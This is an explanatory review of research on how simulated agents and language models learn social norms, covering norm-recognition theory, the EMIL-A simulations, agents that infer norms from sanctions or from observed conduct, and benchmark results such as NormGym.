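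The comparison with children also needs care. *Reading the Room* had no human participants, and the children in the earlier experiments saw actions with objects and faced no hidden sanction. Children gave up stickers to copy actions that looked like a ritual, and reciting a sonnet before every answer looks very much like one. The sonnet should still have been easy to dismiss, because only one of the two agents had the habit.

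### Other explanations for the failure

Gemma-3 4B, a weak model, writes only the newcomer's draft. The model in the module makes the inference and the edits, and the choice of that model had a large effect. Rule-following averaged 69 percent with Gemma 4 31B, 36 percent with Qwen3 8B and 35 percent with GPT-5 nano. But the combinations that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks, so greater ability did not make them more selective. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026. The results are good evidence about models of this size, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that current AI systems can't discern which norms a group enforces.

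Another worry is that the rules are artificial. People who join a group usually have some idea of what its norms are for, and they get dirty looks and hints as well as silence. A model learning a rule about daggers or musical notes has no such help, so it might do better with real customs. But that could also be because it had read about them, an advantage Wynn and colleagues wanted to exclude. The artificiality of the rules also cannot explain why models failed to leave out quirks. The quirks in the first test came from the same list as the rules, so they were equally artificial, and a model could tell them apart only by noticing who did what and how the others responded.

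A more serious problem is that some of the modules' instructions conflict with the rules. The editor in the Contrastive module must produce plain text "with no special characters", but about a third of the rules require a symbol or an emoji. This could account for some of the rules that the module never followed. The Theory of Mind module must ignore differences in length, but two of the rules limit messages to fewer than 30 or 50 words. Such conflicts lower the scores for following rules for reasons unrelated to normative competence. They do not explain over-imitation, though, and an editor that avoided special characters should have copied fewer stars.

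None of the modules could run an experiment. The newcomer took part on a fixed schedule, and each module always applied its best guess, so it had no reason to leave out a suspected feature. When a message containing every quirk got a reply, the reply didn't show that most of the quirks were unnecessary. Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that check whether the group would have sanctioned a response without a given behavior. In the case with the bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", the newcomer had up to 150 rounds, but if it had known that one of the four was the rule, it could have found it with two messages. The first would contain only the bolt and the star, and the reply would show which pair included the rule. The second would contain one feature from that pair.

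## Imitators compared with agents that recognize norms

The newcomer in *Reading the Room* copied much of what the other agents wrote, including habits that nobody enforced. An agent that tried to work out which features the group required would have had a reason to leave those habits out. From the 1990s on, the cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and their colleagues in Rome argued that a norm guides people only if they recognize it as a norm, and that neither copying nor approval explains how they do so. The researchers also built simulated agents that recognize norms and compared them with imitators.

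### The case against imitation and approval

Social scientists have often explained the spread of norms by imitation. Many simulations, for instance, have agents copy whichever behavior is most frequent, most successful or closest to them. Conte and Dignum (2001), in *From Social Monitoring to Normative Influence*, object that this makes a norm the same thing as the usual behavior of a group. Their counterexample is that people know drivers should fasten their seat belts even where many drivers, perhaps most, don't. Someone who could learn norms only from common behavior would conclude there was no such rule.

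The example contradicts any account that equates norms with common behavior, but other accounts can explain it. Bicchieri would say that drivers believe others think they ought to wear a belt, and also see that few do. A learner that responds to penalties could also learn to wear a belt, without knowing that it should, if the police fined it often enough for not wearing one.

The sociologist George Homans argued that people imitate others to win their approval. Conte and Dignum reply that people can tell normative influence from other kinds, even when giving in to either would earn approval. Suppose one colleague asks you to swap desks and another tells you not to smoke in the office. You can please both by doing as they ask, but you know that only smoking would break a rule. This argument is not conclusive, because the two cases usually also differ in their consequences. Refusing to swap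 desks disappoints one person, while smoking may anger everyone, and a learner could learn that difference without any idea of a rule.

Rewards are a harder way to explain how people can urge others to obey the norms, whatever those norms are. A parent may tell a child who is going to stay with another family to follow the rules of the house, even if the parent doesn't know what they are. Nobody has yet rewarded the child for any behavior there, so the child has to understand that the house has rules and then look for them.

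Conte and Dignum therefore replace imitation with a broader idea, social monitoring, in which people use the behavior of others as a guide to their own. A newcomer may watch a group to copy it or to find out which norms are in force. If she is looking for norms, she can also learn from what happens to people who break them. Once she believes that a norm is in force, she can apply it to the people she learned it from. An imitator who notices that she differs from the group can only change her own behavior, while someone who knows the norm may decide that the group is at fault. She can judge others by the norm even if she doesn't follow it herself. For example, people who complain about bad drivers when they are on foot often drive just as badly.

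### Adopting a goal because someone else has it

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, explains how a norm gets from the group into one person's conduct, starting with goal adoption. A person adopts your goal if they want something because they believe you want it, and only for as long as they believe so. If you see that your neighbor wants the last loaf in the shop and decide that you want it too, you are imitating her, whereas if you buy it for her, you have adopted her goal. Adoption can also be self-interested, as when Adam Smith's baker gives customers what they want in order to earn money.

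Norms involve a goal that applies to a whole class of people, roughly "every member of group C is to do A". Someone who accepts this goal and believes she belongs to C can infer that she is to do A. But she has also adopted the goal for everyone else in the group, so when another member fails to do A, she is disappointed as well as surprised. This would explain why some children scolded a puppet that left out a step of "daxing".

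Castelfranchi also holds that accidental conformity does not satisfy a norm. Suppose a pregnant woman on a bus thinks she has a right to your seat, and you get up because the bus has reached your stop. She gets the seat, but you have not acknowledged her right, and you would not have done so by getting up out of pity or for two dollars. The motive also affects what she owes you afterwards, which is gratitude if you acted out of pity but nothing if she had a right to the seat.

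This seems too strong as a claim about all norms. A driver who stops at a red light for fear of the camera has fully complied with traffic law. Castelfranchi allows for such cases by calling fear of sanctions a "sub-ideal" reason to obey. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that accidental conformity is not obedience and gives others little reason to expect the same behavior next time. For example, the woman would have had to stand if she had boarded one stop earlier.

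Ideally, people obey a norm because they recognize the authority behind it, and penalties are unnecessary. Yet every society punishes. Castelfranchi describes this as a paradox, since people use sanctions to teach others to obey for reasons other than avoiding sanctions. The proposed solution is that offenders also learn from punishment that others saw what they did and consider it wrong. They may come to share that judgment and then supervise themselves, which takes less effort and is more reliable than supervision by others because people can hardly hide from themselves. The Valencia experiment is compatible with this, since contributions held up best after punishment combined with a message, but it did not establish why the students kept giving.

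An agent can obey a norm without understanding its purpose. In Castelfranchi's example, a mother wants her child to brush his teeth every evening to prevent decay. The child cannot yet understand decay, and brushes to obey his mother and make her happy. Citizens often obey their government's rules without understanding their purpose either. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can assess the reasons for every public rule. Castelfranchi adds that people who obey on trust have no guarantee that a rule serves the common good rather than the interests of those who made it.

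Recognizing a norm and understanding its purpose are separate abilities. Many people who soak their maize in an alkaline solution may recognize the norm without understanding its purpose. That understanding becomes important in situations the rule does not mention. For example, a child who knows only that he must brush his teeth every evening cannot tell whether to brush again after a late snack.

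### How EMIL-A turns a message into an action

Conte's group turned these ideas into a design for simulated agents called EMIL-A, named after the European research project EMIL (EMergence In the Loop). Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe how it works, using the rule that one must answer when asked:

1. The agent looks for a possible norm. It can observe behavior, hear a plain statement ("When asked, Paul answers") or hear a request ("Could you answer when asked?"). None of these is enough to start the process. The agent considers a norm only when someone says what people must, must not or may do, or calls an action right or wrong, as in "It is impolite not to answer when asked".
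2. The agent then looks for confirmation. If the share of people it sees complying passes a threshold, it forms the normative belief that one must answer when asked, and stores it in long-term memory. If no confirmation arrives within a fixed time, it drops the idea.
3. The agent decides whether to adopt the goal of answering when asked. It does so if it expects that this will help it achieve some goal it already has.
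4. The agent acts on the new goal unless the goal is already fulfilled or conflicts with a more important one. In either case, it puts the goal aside until circumstances change.
5. The agent keeps track of the norm's salience, meaning how active the norm seems to be in the group. It ranks its normative beliefs by salience and updates the ranking in response to events.

The first two steps keep the agent from mistaking a habit for a norm. In *Reading the Room*, nobody said that messages must contain stars, so an EMIL-A agent would not have taken the stars for a rule. It would also have missed the real rule, that messages must contain a lightning bolt, because nobody stated that rule and the community enforced it only by silence. Many of the children who copied the useless turning of the clock hand inferred a norm, although they had not heard that anyone must turn it. EMIL-A requires more evidence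 than these children did, which makes it more cautious but less realistic.

The confirmation step also conflicts with the seat-belt example. If the threshold is 50 percent and an agent sees 30 percent of drivers wearing belts, it will never form the normative belief, no matter how many people tell it that belts are compulsory. A threshold of 20 percent would fix this case, but the agent would still miss a norm that hardly anyone acts on, such as reciprocity among the starving Ik.

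The third step departs from Castelfranchi's ideal, because the agent adopts a norm only as a means to something else. In *Simulation and NorMAS*, a survey of research that simulates norms, Balke, Cranefield and colleagues point out that EMIL-A agents still evaluate norms by their individual desires. Such an agent may obey solely to escape punishment, but it differs from a driver who thinks only about the camera, because its goal depends on the belief that a norm is in force. On Hart's account of acceptance, people may also accept a rule out of self-interest.

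### A world of three colors

Cecconi and colleagues tested a simplified version of EMIL-A that implements only norm recognition. In their simulation, the "three colored world", agents move around a grid and color the cells they stand on red, black or gray. Each agent has some probability of trying to interfere as little as possible with the colors already around it, and some probability of imitating its neighbors. Agents that recognize norms can also follow the most salient norm about which color to use, and they send one another messages such as "You must use gray".

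The interference from painting a cell depends on how many cells of each color the agent can see:

- Red: 2 × black cells + 0.75 × gray cells
- Black: 2 × red cells + 0.75 × gray cells
- Gray: 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

Red and black therefore clash badly, while gray clashes mildly with both. For an agent that sees eight colored cells, the formulas give:

| Cells in view | Paint red | Paint black | Paint gray |
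|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red, 4 black | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 red, 2 black | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 red, 4 gray | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 8 red | 0 | 16 | 6 |

For an agent that wants to avoid interference, gray is the best choice when red and black are fairly evenly mixed. If no gray is in view and the rarer color makes up less than three eighths of the cells, the agent does best to use the majority color. An imitator also uses the majority color, so both kinds of agent then make the world more uniform.

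The researchers varied the percentage of norm-recognizers and averaged 30 runs for each condition. Without any norm-recognizers, the world always ended up all gray, all red or all black. With norm-recognizers, more cells ended up gray, and the world often kept two colors, one of which was always gray. The number of two-color outcomes rose in proportion to the percentage of norm-recognizers.

Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity but does not ensure that the regularity is desirable. They are right, and this matters when some alternatives are better than others. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, but if a group settles on a wasteful way of fishing, imitation gives its members no reason to change.

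The experiment gives less support to the claim in the paper's title that norms can make the world better. By the simulation's measure, an entirely red world is perfect, because painting another cell red causes no interference. Where red and gray are evenly mixed, painting a cell either color causes some. Nothing in the agents' world makes a red ending worse than a gray one, and the researchers acknowledge that gray is better only if there is an independent reason to prefer it. They suggest that gray could stand for behavior that is less likely to cause conflict, or for a more sustainable use of the environment.

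It is also unclear why the norms favored gray, since the messages could prescribe any of the three colors and Cecconi and colleagues do not explain how an agent chooses one. Agents may begin by prescribing the color that suits them. Early in a run, while the colors are still mixed, that would often be gray, and the norm would then preserve this choice after the reason for it had gone. If so, the outcome depends on when the norms form, and a world that started mostly red might have produced a norm of painting red.

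The greater variety arises because an agent that keeps to the color its norm prescribes does not switch when its neighbors use another. A few agents without normative beliefs would also prevent the world from becoming uniform if they picked a color at random and kept to it. Adding such agents to the comparison would have shown how much of the effect came from recognizing norms and how much from persistence.

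### Norm detectives and majority followers

In another simulation, Andrighetto and Cecconi (2013), in *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies*, compared imitators with norm-recognizers, or "norm detectives", in a highly fragmented society. The agents moved among four settings, each of which offered three actions. Two of the actions were available only in that setting, while the third, such as standing in line, was available in all four. The imitators did whatever was most common in their current setting and remembered nothing when they moved on. They did not reach a stable agreement on one action, whereas the norm-recognizers converged on the action that all four settings shared.

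Norm recognition thus increased variety in one simulation and uniformity in the other, and the researchers counted both results in its favor. Both results can be correct because the simulated worlds differ. Norms kept agents from yielding to their neighbors in the world of colors, while agents in the world of settings carried norms from one place to the next. So neither variety nor uniformity is by itself a sign that agents recognize norms.

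An independent replication by Bradford, in *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*, makes it easier to see where the convergence comes from. In this version, a norm detective treats an action as a norm if two conditions hold. The share of agents it has seen performing the action must exceed its personal threshold, which lies somewhere between 0 and 70 percent. The messages it has received about the action must also reach a total strength above 1. If m is the strength so far and r the strength of a new message, the agent updates the total according to

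m ← m² + r

The strength also declines between messages as the agent forgets. If we ignore forgetting, three messages of strength 0.5 are enough, since they take the total from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to about 1.06. Messages of strength 0.25 or less can never create a norm by themselves, because squaring removes at least as much as they add once the total reaches 0.5. Bradford uses weak messages to represent plain statements and strong ones to represent judgments of right and wrong, so an agent that heard only weak messages would not form a norm, however often people repeated them.

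The varied thresholds also help with seat belts. If 30 percent of drivers wear them and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 70 percent, about 43 percent of agents can recognize the norm, provided they also hear enough about it.

Bradford objects that the original result depends on the one action that all the settings share. This action has an advantage from the start, because if the agents are spread evenly over the four settings and choose at random, a third of them perform it and only a twelfth perform each of the eight local actions. An agent that moves to another setting can also still use a norm about the shared action, but not one about a local action. Agents with a memory are therefore likely to converge on the shared action if they converge on anything. Without a shared action, they could not all agree on one behavior.

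Another problem with the replication is that standing in line replaces the activities people do it for, such as buying a ticket or seeing a doctor. If every agent stands in line everywhere, the settings are no longer distinct. A more realistic version would let agents perform an action specific to each setting while following a general norm about how to perform it. Researchers could then test whether an agent that has learned to wait its turn at the bakery does the same at the clinic, which is closer to how people use norms.

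The result changed when Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, put up barriers that kept agents from moving between settings. The norm-recognizers then formed new norms regardless of which actions were most frequent. This supports Conte and Dignum's distinction between what is normal and what is normative, at least as a possibility. An agent that follows the majority could not have behaved this way, because it responds only to the most frequent action.

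### Agents that internalize a norm

EMIL-A agents weigh the advantages of following a norm. An extended design, EMIL-I-A, lets agents internalize a norm and comply without this calculation. An agent internalizes a norm once it has reached the same decision about it ten times in a row and the norm's salience is at its maximum of 1. It still tracks salience, and gives up the norm if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a competing norm has become more salient. An emergency can also interrupt the habit, as when a driver with a green light stops to let an ambulance through.

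A norm's salience to an agent depends on what the agent does and observes. Complying with the norm, hearing someone invoke it, and a punishment that comes with a message each have a weight of 0.99. A punishment without a message has a weight of 0.33, and an unpunished violation has a weight of −0.66. The agents respond more to messages than to punishment alone because the designers weighted them that way, taking the values and their ranking from psychological research by Robert Cialdini and colleagues.

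The designers tested EMIL-I-A in a simulated online market where 50 agents provide one another with services. Sharing a service ties up the provider for a while, so a selfish agent does best by using others' services and never sharing its own. Two norms compete in this market. One requires agents to share whenever asked, and the other requires them to share only while they can still offer high quality. The comparison agents learn from reward alone.

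The more internalizers the market contained, the more exchanges succeeded. The internalizers also adapted when conditions changed. In one test, providers could at first serve any number of clients, and most agents internalized the norm of always sharing. When the limit dropped to three clients, they replaced this norm with the one about quality. This suggests that agents can internalize a norm without following it blindly, since these agents stopped calculating but could start again.

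The comparison does not show that internalization caused the success. The reward learners never punish anyone, because punishing loses them a point and gains them nothing. The internalizers ignore this loss when they decide whether to punish, so replacing reward learners with internalizers also adds agents that punish to the market. The experiment did not include agents that recognize norms and punish violations but still calculate their own gains and losses, which would have been the obvious comparison.

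If no agent in the simulation knew the norms at the start, none ever recognized one, because nobody stated a rule or punished anyone in its name. Starting with five agents out of 50 who knew the norms was enough for others to begin recognizing them. EMIL-I-A can explain how a norm spreads and takes hold, but not how the first members of a group come to think that something is required.

### What the designers built in

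In all of these simulations, the designers did part of the work of recognizing norms for the agents. Each message that reaches an EMIL-A agent carries a label identifying it as a statement, a request, an obligation or a judgment. People have to work this out for themselves. "We take our shoes off here" has the form of a statement, but a host who says it to a guest is usually stating a rule. An agent that relied on the label "statement" would treat the remark as a description of behavior. The labels are similar to the colored marks in the berry world, which showed the agents who had broken the taboo.

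The norm-recognizers also remember more than the imitators, receive messages that the imitators do not use, and stick to a choice when those around them do something else. If we changed the message "You must use gray" to "I vote for gray" and renamed the list of norms a list of favorites, the program would run exactly as before. The simulations therefore show that memory, messages and persistence affect how a group behaves, but they do not isolate the effect of representing something as a norm.

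Defenders of the approach could answer that to represent a norm is to have a mental state that arises when people say what one must do, applies to a whole class of people, guides the agent's own conduct and leads it to correct others. If an agent had a list that did all this, it would hardly matter what the programmer called it. This answer is reasonable and resembles Hart's approach of examining how a person uses a rule. But the agents in the world of colors fit only part of the description. They tell one another which color to use, yet Cecconi and colleagues describe no reaction to an agent that uses a different one.

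The simulations also don't show that people process norms the way EMIL-A does. The psychologist Warren Thorngate reviewed *Minding Norms*, the book that sets out the architecture. He welcomed it as an advance but noted that many of its assumptions could be tested against existing research on socialization and conformity. The experiments on children already cast doubt on the assumption that someone has to say "must" first. Others question whether people consult stored norms at all, and suggest that human norm-following is itself learned pattern completion.

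The seat-belt argument shows, independently of this, that people can know a norm even when most of them don't follow it. Researchers could test whether an artificial agent has this kind of knowledge by using the feature that Castelfranchi puts at the center of the theory, that a norm applies to a class of agents. In such a test, agents would hear that drivers must use gray while pedestrians may use any color. The imitators would have the same memory as the norm-recognizers and receive the same messages, but would treat each message as a vote for a color. A pedestrian would then become a driver. If it has understood the norm, it should switch to gray at once, without seeing a driver or hearing another message, and it should object to drivers who use red but not to pedestrians who do. An imitator that counts votes would have no reason to do either.

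## Agents that infer the rule from sanctions or from conduct

EMIL-A agents learn a norm only when someone states it, and in the berry experiment the program set what was taboo and marked the offenders. In two later designs, the agents work out more for themselves. They learn what a group requires from the behavior its members punish in one design, and from what the members do in the other, even if nobody ever punishes anyone.

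### A classifier trained on punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave reinforcement learners a beam for zapping one another but did not specify what would count as an offense. Whenever another agent is within range, an agent can punish it by zapping, which counts as disapproval, or hold back, which counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions, including those it did not see.

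Each agent has two neural networks. One is a classifier, which takes the punisher's view just before a decision and predicts whether the group would disapprove. It learns from the shared record. The other network chooses the agent's actions, using the classifier's prediction and the agent's own view of the world. The design also adds a reward for punishing in line with the group:

| | Classifier predicts disapproval | Classifier predicts approval |
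|---|---|---|
| **Agent zaps** | +α | −β |
| **Agent does not zap** | 0 | 0 |

Vinitsky and colleagues set the penalty for a zap that goes against the group (β) at twice the reward for a zap in line with it (α). The agent gets no such reward for complying. Its reason to comply is to avoid being zapped. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second zap within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps.

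### Two problems of working together

In the first environment, 16 agents share a field with 384 places for berries, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half get 2 points for a green berry and 1 for any other, so no agent prefers blue.

Each berry patch grows at a rate proportional to the number of berries of its color, so the total growth of a color is roughly proportional to the square of that number. An even mix yields 3 × 128² = 49,152 units of growth, and a single color yields 384² = 147,456, three times as much. If an agent could eat one berry in a given time from an even mix, it could eat three from a field of one color. Ignoring the time spent planting and the losses from punishment, its points would be:

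| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |

Any single color is better for everyone than a mix, but the agents disagree about which is best, and each would rather eat while others plant. The second environment poses a similar problem, because apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both environments, agents take on the color of their latest work and tend to turn gray when they eat without working, so a gray agent is usually a free rider.

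### How a weak pattern grows into a norm

At first the agents zap one another more or less at random, or to get a rival away from a berry. Slight patterns arise by chance, and the classifier exaggerates them because its training gives all the zaps together the same weight as all the decisions not to zap, although zaps are much rarer. It therefore predicts disapproval wherever zaps are more common than average.

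Suppose that agents meet gray and colored agents equally often, and zap 3 percent of the gray ones and 2 percent of the colored ones. Gray agents then make up 60 percent of those zapped and about 50 percent of those left alone. For a gray agent, an accurate classifier would give

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.55

and for a colored agent about 0.44. The cutoff is 0.5, so agents now earn a reward for zapping gray agents and lose points for zapping the others. They zap gray agents more often, which strengthens the pattern in the record and gives everyone a reason to work. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

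They compared these agents with otherwise similar learners that had no classifier, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. With the classifier, a single color filled more than half the field on average. Groups with the classifier also earned more in both games, even after subtracting the losses from punishment and leaving out the built-in reward for zapping. They zapped about as often as groups without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how they used the beam.

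The bandwagon effect does not always lead to a good norm. Some groups settled on blue, although no agent does better with blue than with red or green. If early planters happen to favor blue and zap free riders, the classifier learns to classify planting blue as approved.

The design also depends on two conditions that real groups seldom meet. The first is that the classifier stops learning partway through training. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop it because otherwise the groups' earnings in the cleaning game rose early and then collapsed. Once agents stop committing an offense, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may lose what it learned about how the group treats that offense. But an agent whose classifier no longer learns cannot detect a change in a norm. The second condition is a full public record of punishments. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves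 did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with the full record.

Agents could also consult an institution that says which acts are acceptable. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes language-model agents that learn how much weight to give an institution by comparing its judgments with the community's. When enough other agents ignored an institution, the learner learned to ignore it too.

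According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), behavior is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Planting the dominant color meets this definition. The definition concerns the group and does not require any agent to have a normative belief. The agents resemble Hart's observer at the traffic light, who can predict trouble, except that they also join in the punishing. The reward for agreeing with the classifier applies only to zapping others, so an agent could learn to zap free riders while free riding itself, as long as it went unpunished.

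### Assuming that the group has norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that assume the others share a set of norms, know them and mostly comply while pursuing their own interests. Each agent only has to work out what those norms are.

Oldenburg and Tan use a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act repeatedly, their actions change the state of the world, and each collects its own rewards. They add beliefs about norms and a penalty for breaking them. Each norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise. It may be a prohibition, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, or an obligation, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps if more than 30 percent of it is dirty.

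Let ν be a candidate norm, P(ν) the agent's belief that it is in force, and C the cost of breaking it. An action that brings a reward R and breaks ν is worth

R − P(ν) × C

In the experiments, agents used shortcuts to decide which norms to follow. Some obeyed every norm whose probability had reached 95 percent. Others picked a set of norms at random, favoring the likelier ones, followed it for 10 or 15 steps, and then picked again.

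The agent updates its belief after each action it observes:

P(ν given action) ∝ P(action given ν) × P(ν)

The agent uses Bayes' rule, as Fido did to interpret a scolding. To estimate how likely an action would be under the norm, it works out the value Q of each option for the agent it is watching. It assumes that the other agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^Q, so better options are more likely but not certain.

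### An apple left on the tree

Suppose a newcomer watches an agent walk past a nearby apple. In Oldenburg and Tan's settings, an apple is worth 1, breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1, and each candidate norm starts with a probability of 5 percent. To simplify, assume the agent can only take the apple or walk on, and that walking on is worth 0.

- **Without a norm,** taking the apple is worth 1, so the agent walks on with probability 1 / (e + 1), or about 27 percent.
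- **With a norm against taking it,** the apple is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent is equally likely to take it or walk on.

Each time the agent passes up the apple, the odds that the norm exists increase by a factor of 0.50 / 0.27, or about 1.86. They start at 1 to 19:

| Apples passed up | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 96% |

After seeing the agent refuse ten such apples, the newcomer stops taking them too. If it then sees the agent take one, the probability drops to just under 95 percent and the newcomer no longer complies. What the newcomer learns depends on how strictly it expects others to follow their norms. If it assumed that others lose 5 points when they violate a norm, it would need only five refusals to reach 97 percent, but a single taken apple would lower this to 46 percent.

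The inference also assumes that the other agent wants the apple, since an agent that is not hungry behaves just like one that obeys. And if the apple is on someone else's land, leaving it there supports several rules, such as "Don't take apples", "Don't enter other people's land" and "Don't take apples from other people's land". A careful reasoner would treat these as competing explanations, but Oldenburg and Tan's agents update their belief in each rule separately to save computation, so they can come to believe all three.

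### Learning norms, passing them on and inventing them

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, and had to work out which of 68 possible norms they were following. It learned most of the five within 300 steps. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, in which its average belief reached only 40 percent. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

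The newcomer also inferred many norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it believed in were real, which is roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty, apparently because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Keupp and colleagues' term "promiscuous normativity" fits these agents as well as it fits children.

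Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that reinforcement learners need. But their own agents began with a list of possible norms, a working model of the world and knowledge of what others wanted, whereas Vinitsky's agents had to learn from pixels how to get around and gather food. The speed shows how much an agent gains from expecting norms of a known form, but the contrast is not a fair comparison of two ways of learning.

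Oldenburg and Tan tested whether norms would outlast the agents that started them by replacing each of six agents with a newcomer at the end of its life. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to disappear, and did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps. When an obligation applies only to cleaners, a young cleaner has just one older cleaner to learn from. The agents in this experiment also picked a new set of norms every 10 steps, so they could abandon a duty halfway through, and the young would then have nothing to observe.

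In the last experiment, three newcomers started without any norms and came to agree on some. When one agent happened to try out a rule, the others took its behavior as evidence for the rule and became more likely to follow it. This is another bandwagon effect, but it doesn't require punishment. Many of the resulting norms were useless. A ban on moving when the river was very dirty emerged in about 8 of 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east in about 6. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), which extends the approach to healthcare, also warns that such agents may learn useless or even irrational norms.

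### Evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it

Nobody punished anyone in Oldenburg and Tan's experiments. They argue that a sanction normally does two jobs, giving evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. Someone who gets a dirty look for walking on the grass learns that there is a rule and also wants to avoid another look. Designers of machines can separate the two by building in the motive and leaving only the norm to learn:

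| Agents | Source of information about the norm | Motive to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Berry agents | Their own losses, and marks that the program puts on offenders | Avoiding punishment |
| Classifier agents | A public record of punishments | Avoiding punishment |
| Bayesian agents | What other agents do | A built-in cost |

Informing agents about a norm is harder to separate from motivating them to follow it when they learn only from rewards. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated a pandemic in which healthy agents could force an infected agent into quarantine, warn it about the penalty or hint at their displeasure. With hints and quarantine, 97.5 percent of agents ended up healthy, compared with 76.3 percent with warnings and quarantine and 77.6 percent with quarantine alone. The hints changed the agents' motives as well as their information, so this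 result doesn't establish that subtle information works best. The program turned each warning into half the penalty for quarantine and each hint into 30 percent of it, and agents that received hints also got an immediate emotional reward or penalty.

Rewarding agents directly for following a norm can work when the designers already know the norm. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports a test with pedestrians and vehicles. Reinforcement learners did poorly when rewarded only for their task. When they were also rewarded for following three principles, including making outcomes predictable, they did about as well as language models that followed the same principles.

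People need no extra motive to follow some norms. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) treats a norm as a belief that prescribes one's own action and describes what the other person will do. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. Each gets 3 points if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. A driver who sees red and expects the other to see green does best to stop, since stopping earns 1 point and going earns 0. But if the other driver also sees red, and stops, more than half the time, going earns more points on average, so the driver needs some further reason to stop.

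### Language models that know less than they could follow

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether language models can learn a norm from both kinds of evidence. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place such as a café, where a hidden norm governs, for example, which door to use or how to line up. A red X appears on any agent that breaks it. The newcomer then has to run errands using the norm as it understands it, on routes where the shortest path would break the real one. The models' scores on familiar layouts were:

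| Newcomer | Errands completed without breaking the norm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after hearing the norm | 90.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed the norm once it had learned what the norm was, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. People reached 88 percent, but this figure is based on the best of about four attempts at each norm, so it overstates how well a typical person would do.

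The models learned most from their own punishments, less from those of others, and hardly anything from seeing others comply, which is the only evidence Oldenburg and Tan's agents had. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this rule without penalty. Every violation in *NormGym* brings a red X, so one such move was enough to refute the rule, but the model dropped it only after a penalty of its own.

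Li and colleagues also gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook this habit for the norm, whereas the smaller models in *Reading the Room* freely copied such habits. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only eight norms that the model had already mastered, and its performance still dropped on two of them.

After training in both choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions, a small model that had failed every test passed 13.7 percent of them. Training in judging alone brought no improvement. The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others.

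### Is a built-in cost just another fine?

The cost in Oldenburg and Tan's design resembles a fine built into the agent. If breaking a norm brings a gain v and the agent has a chance q of paying a fine f, its expected payoff is v − qf. With the built-in cost, the expected payoff is v − P(ν)C. In both cases, the agent does better by breaking the norm if the gain is large enough. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue more generally that agents trained on scored behavior learn norms as prices.

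But q depends on whether anyone is watching, while P(ν) depends on whether the norm is in force. If the traffic camera breaks, q falls to zero and P(ν) stays the same, whereas P(ν) falls if the group gives up the norm, even if the camera still works. An agent with the built-in cost therefore conforms because it takes the norm to be in force, which is what norm adoption means. A large gain can still outweigh the cost, but people who have adopted a norm also break it when enough is at stake.

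Researchers nevertheless often test motives by raising the stakes. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, trained tall agents that could pick fruit for a short partner and that lost points, at one of three rates, for getting ahead of that partner. As helping took more time, the agents with the highest rate kept helping the most, while those with the lowest stopped. Mao and colleagues do not conclude that the helpful agents had better motives, because those agents may simply have been inflexible. To rule this out, the same agents would have to respond normally when a morally neutral task became more demanding. Even then, the test would mainly measure how large a penalty the designers had built in, not whether that penalty depended on a norm.

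The Bayesian agents still fail Hart's test, because they don't criticize offenders and treat a violation only as evidence that the norm may not exist. The classifier agents do punish violations, but their own compliance depends on how others treat them. Oldenburg and Tan suggest adding a norm that requires agents to punish offenders, which would combine punishment with compliance that doesn't depend on how others treat the agent.

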